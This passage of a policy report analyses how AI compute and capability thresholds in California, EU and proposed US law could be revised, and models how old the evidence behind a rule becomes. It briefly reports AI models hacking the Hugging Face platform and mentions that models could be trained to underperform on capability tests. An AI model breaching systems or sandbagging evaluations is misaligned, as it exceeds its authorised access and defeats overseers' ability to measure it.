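Critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues that governments must lower it once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks 10^25, the figure in a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, is already too low. He warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He argues that small companies would struggle with the fixed costs of compliance, which would favour their larger rivals.

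Both arguments can be right because they assume different purposes for the threshold. A threshold meant to catch a dangerous level of ability has to fall as training gets more efficient, while one meant to identify the leading companies has to rise. California's law directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favours raising it. If legislators raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 would fall outside the law, even if it were far more capable than the models that worried them in 2025.

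A separate test of company size can address much of Sacks's objection without raising the threshold. Legislators added a revenue test of $100 million to California's bill to avoid overburdening small startups, according to a July 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee, and later raised it to $500 million. However, a small company could train a dangerous model cheaply and escape the heaviest duties.

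Regulators reviewing a threshold will find little agreement on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals relevant to international AI agreements. Only four would ban training above a specified amount of computation, and that amount ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change both the threshold and the list of high-risk uses through a delegated act, a legal instrument for amending the less essential parts of a law. It can also add capability benchmarks this way, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives as an example of how regulators could revise thresholds quickly.

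The Commission has been slow to use this power. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold reflected the technology of late 2023, and dozens of models were about to pass it. Because the AI Act sets no date for a change, the Commission has not missed a deadline.

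California's Department of Technology has a deadline, but it cannot change the number in the law's definitions. Earlier drafts of the bill let the state's Attorney General update the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power and left the department to advise the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The department stopped accepting outside submissions for its first report on June 1, 2026, 19 months before a bill based on that report would normally take effect. If AI time horizons kept growing at the latest rate, they would double about five times in those 19 months.

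The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. Both favour a simple count of training operations over a measure of ability, which nobody knows until the model exists.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from January 2027, with the approval of a new board (California Legislature's *SB 1047*). If the agency missed the first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force (Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). The bill would also have adjusted its dollar thresholds for inflation automatically. Legislators could adjust computing thresholds automatically only if they had an agreed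 measure of training efficiency, and the published estimates differ by a factor of 20.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that leaving updates to legislators is tolerable in California, where they pass hundreds of bills a year. Congress, however, can take years to amend a law even when members broadly agree. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, would similarly let a new state commission adjust the 10^26 figure by regulation. The main drawback of this flexibility is that developers would find it harder to know which rules will apply when they finish a model.

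### How old the evidence behind a rule is

A simple model, devised for this report, makes it easier to compare schedules. Suppose an agency settles on its evidence and then takes *D* months to turn it into a binding rule. It plans to replace the rule every *T* months, and each replacement comes *L* months late.

On the day the rule takes effect, the evidence behind it is *D* months old. The rule stays in force for *T* + *L* months, so the evidence is *D* + *T* + *L* months old on the last day. The average is halfway between the two:

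average age of the evidence = *D* + (*T* + *L*)/2

The table applies the formula to three schedules, using the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. All figures except the doublings and growth are in months.

| Schedule | *D* | *T* | *L* | Average age | Doublings of the time horizon | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year cycle, on time | 15 | 24 | 0 | 27 | 7.5 | about 180-fold |
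| Two-year cycle, usual delay | 15 | 24 | 12.7 | 33 | 9.3 | about 600-fold |
| One-year cycle, fast procedure | 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3.3 | about 10-fold |

Fifteen months is slightly less than US agencies take on average to turn a significant proposal into a final rule when they have a deadline, and it leaves no time for the work before the proposal. Agencies miss deadlines by an average of 386 days, which is the 12.7-month delay. Finishing in six months would require a shortcut, such as the automatic adoption that Congress allows for infant products.

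If efficiency improved threefold a year, a computing threshold meant to catch a particular level of ability would be about 12 times too high if it were based on evidence 27 months old, and three times too high if the evidence were 12 months old. At the 60-fold rate, the threshold would be 60 times too high after a year, so no realistic schedule could keep it accurate.

Writing the rule a month faster lowers the average age of its evidence by a month, but shortening the interval between rules by a month lowers it by only half a month. Starting from the on-time two-year cycle, an agency could cut the average age from 27 months to 21 either by writing the rule in nine months or by replacing it every 12. Writing the rule faster would probably take fewer staff than replacing it every 12 months, which doubles the number of rules to write.

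By this measure, the usual benefit of a deadline is small. For significant rules, deadlines shorten the time from proposal to final rule by about 21 days, which would lower the average age of the evidence by about a fifth of a doubling period. Updating the rule regularly would help much more. If an agency issued one rule and never updated it, the evidence behind it would average 45 months old over the rule's first five years. Replacing the rule every two years would cut that average to 33 months, even with the usual delay.

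The formula can understate the age of a late agency's evidence, because it assumes that the agency starts late and uses fresh evidence. If an agency collected its evidence on time and then took an extra 12.7 months to finish, the average age of its evidence would be 46 months, or nearly 13 doublings. A late agency should therefore update its evidence before it finishes, but in the US a large change to the text may require a new proposal.

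An agency could also start work on a rule before the law requires one. In December 2026 Newsom planned an executive order to let California agencies speed up work on AI rules before the legislature passes them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). That could shorten the wait for a first rule, but any evidence the agencies collected would age while legislators debated. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and the next governor could drop the order.

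### What happens if the agency does nothing

The formula describes agencies that eventually act. Many do not, so the legal result of inaction matters at least as much as the schedule.

| Design | If the agency does nothing | Who gains from delay | Age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time deadline | No rule appears until a court orders one, if anyone sues | Companies that want no rule | Grows without limit after the rule appears |
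| Deadline with a hammer | The default in the statute takes effect | Anyone who prefers the default | As old as the statute, if the default takes effect |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends, unless the legislature renews it | Companies that oppose the rule | At most *D* + *T*, and then there is no rule |
| Periodic revision | The old rule stays in force | Anyone who prefers the old rule | *D* + (*T* + *L*)/2 on average |
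| Revision triggered by capability | The old rule stays in force | Anyone who prefers the old rule, or can dispute the measurement | Depends on how fast capabilities change |

Periodic revision has the safest default for a safety standard, but an old rule can survive for decades, as the US lead standard did. A legislature could reduce that risk by attaching a hammer to each revision, so that a new rule takes effect automatically if no one acts. In California, for example, the department's recommended definitions could take effect after 90 days unless legislators passed a law to stop them. If the department reported on January 1, 2027, the new definitions would start in April 2027 instead of January 2028, which is nine months, or two and a half doublings, earlier.

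Such a change would give officials power that California's legislators kept for themselves in 2025, and it would work only if the department produced a recommendation. In case the department does not deliver its report, legislators would also need to write a default in advance, such as an automatic cut in the threshold. That cut could easily be the wrong size, because estimates of training efficiency vary widely.

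### Revision triggered by a measured capability

Fixed deadlines don't adjust to the pace of the technology. Legislators could instead require an agency to revise its standard whenever a measure of AI ability rises by a set amount. If the trigger were three doublings of the time horizon since the agency last settled its evidence, and each revision took six months to write, then at a doubling time of 3.6 months the agency would start a new revision about every 11 months. The evidence would average 3.2 doublings old, almost the same as under the one-year cycle.

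The two designs differ when the speed of progress changes. If the doubling time fell to two months, the evidence would average six doublings old under the one-year cycle and 4.5 under the trigger. If it rose to 6.4 months, METR's estimate for all models since 2019, the trigger would require a revision only every 19 months, leaving the agency more time for other work. A trigger cannot eliminate the months spent writing each revision, which account for three of the 4.5 doublings at a two-month doubling time.

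Published proposals already tie legal duties to measured capability, and tying revisions of a standard to it would be a small extension. The California ballot measure would cover companies whose systems exceed a capability threshold that the new commission defines, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, presents tentative ideas for controlling when companies develop AI above a specified capability level.

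*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, proposes more specifically that companies devote a quarter of their computing power to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the ECI, an Epoch AI index that combines benchmark results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Five points used to correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the remaining 36 points would take about seven doublings, or roughly two years at the latest rate. A date that far away would be easy to agree on now, but the estimate depends on a relation between ECI points and time horizon that may no longer hold.

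Measurement is the main weakness of these designs. A trigger set at 30 hours, for example, would have been beyond what METR's older tasks could measure reliably. Companies could dispute the score or train their models to do badly on the chosen test. An index of released models would also miss stronger ones that companies use only internally. A legislature could guard against these failures by requiring the agency to revise the standard after three doublings or 18 months, whichever came first.

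### Where the model is too simple

The formula treats all parts of a standard as if they aged at the same rate, but general duties last much longer than numbers. California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for those disclosures, according to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis. Companies can therefore keep these documents current without a change in the law.

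That durability comes with a weak duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company could publish a framework admitting it does almost nothing about these risks, or abandon a commitment by posting a new policy. A general law can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to computation. When OpenAI's models hacked the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, less than a year after Newsom signed the law, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

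In November, a state report recommended that California set baseline safety standards itself, require more incident reports and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). More detailed standards would need more frequent revision. A sensible statute would set the general duties and leave thresholds, tests and reporting categories to regulations that an agency can change.

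A doubling of the time horizon does not correspond to a fixed increase in risk either. The proposal for a trigger at 205 points relies on the assumption that danger doubles with every five points, which its writer admits is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels that come closer to measuring risk. US agencies would define these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards at each higher level, as in laboratory biosafety levels. They could revise the cyberattack levels more often than the others if that danger changed faster. But the framework would give several agencies only six months to agree on and publish the levels, and few US agencies have done anything comparable in that time.

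Frequent revision also burdens companies, a cost the formula leaves out. A developer may plan a large training run many months ahead, and a new threshold could bring the model under the law halfway through training. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If each state updated its definitions on its own schedule, developers would have to keep track of several sets of changing definitions. Regulators could apply each new threshold only to training that starts after they announce it, but this would delay its effect by the length of a training run.

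Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma: a government may entrench an ineffective policy by acting early, or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. They see California's reporting duties as a way to ease the dilemma, because companies have to keep supplying evidence. This could also shorten *D*, since the agency would not have to start collecting evidence from scratch for each revision.

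Agencies still need staff to check that evidence and write the rules. If an agency replaced a rule every 12 months and needed 15 months to write each one, a second team would have to start before the first had finished. If 165 models exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, as forecast, each of the 36 people whom Stan counted in the EU's evaluation unit would have four or five models to follow, and time spent revising the standard would reduce the time they had for testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports strengthening rules repeatedly as capabilities develop, and also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Without stronger institutions, an agency on a one-year cycle would probably miss its deadlines or reissue the old rule unchanged.
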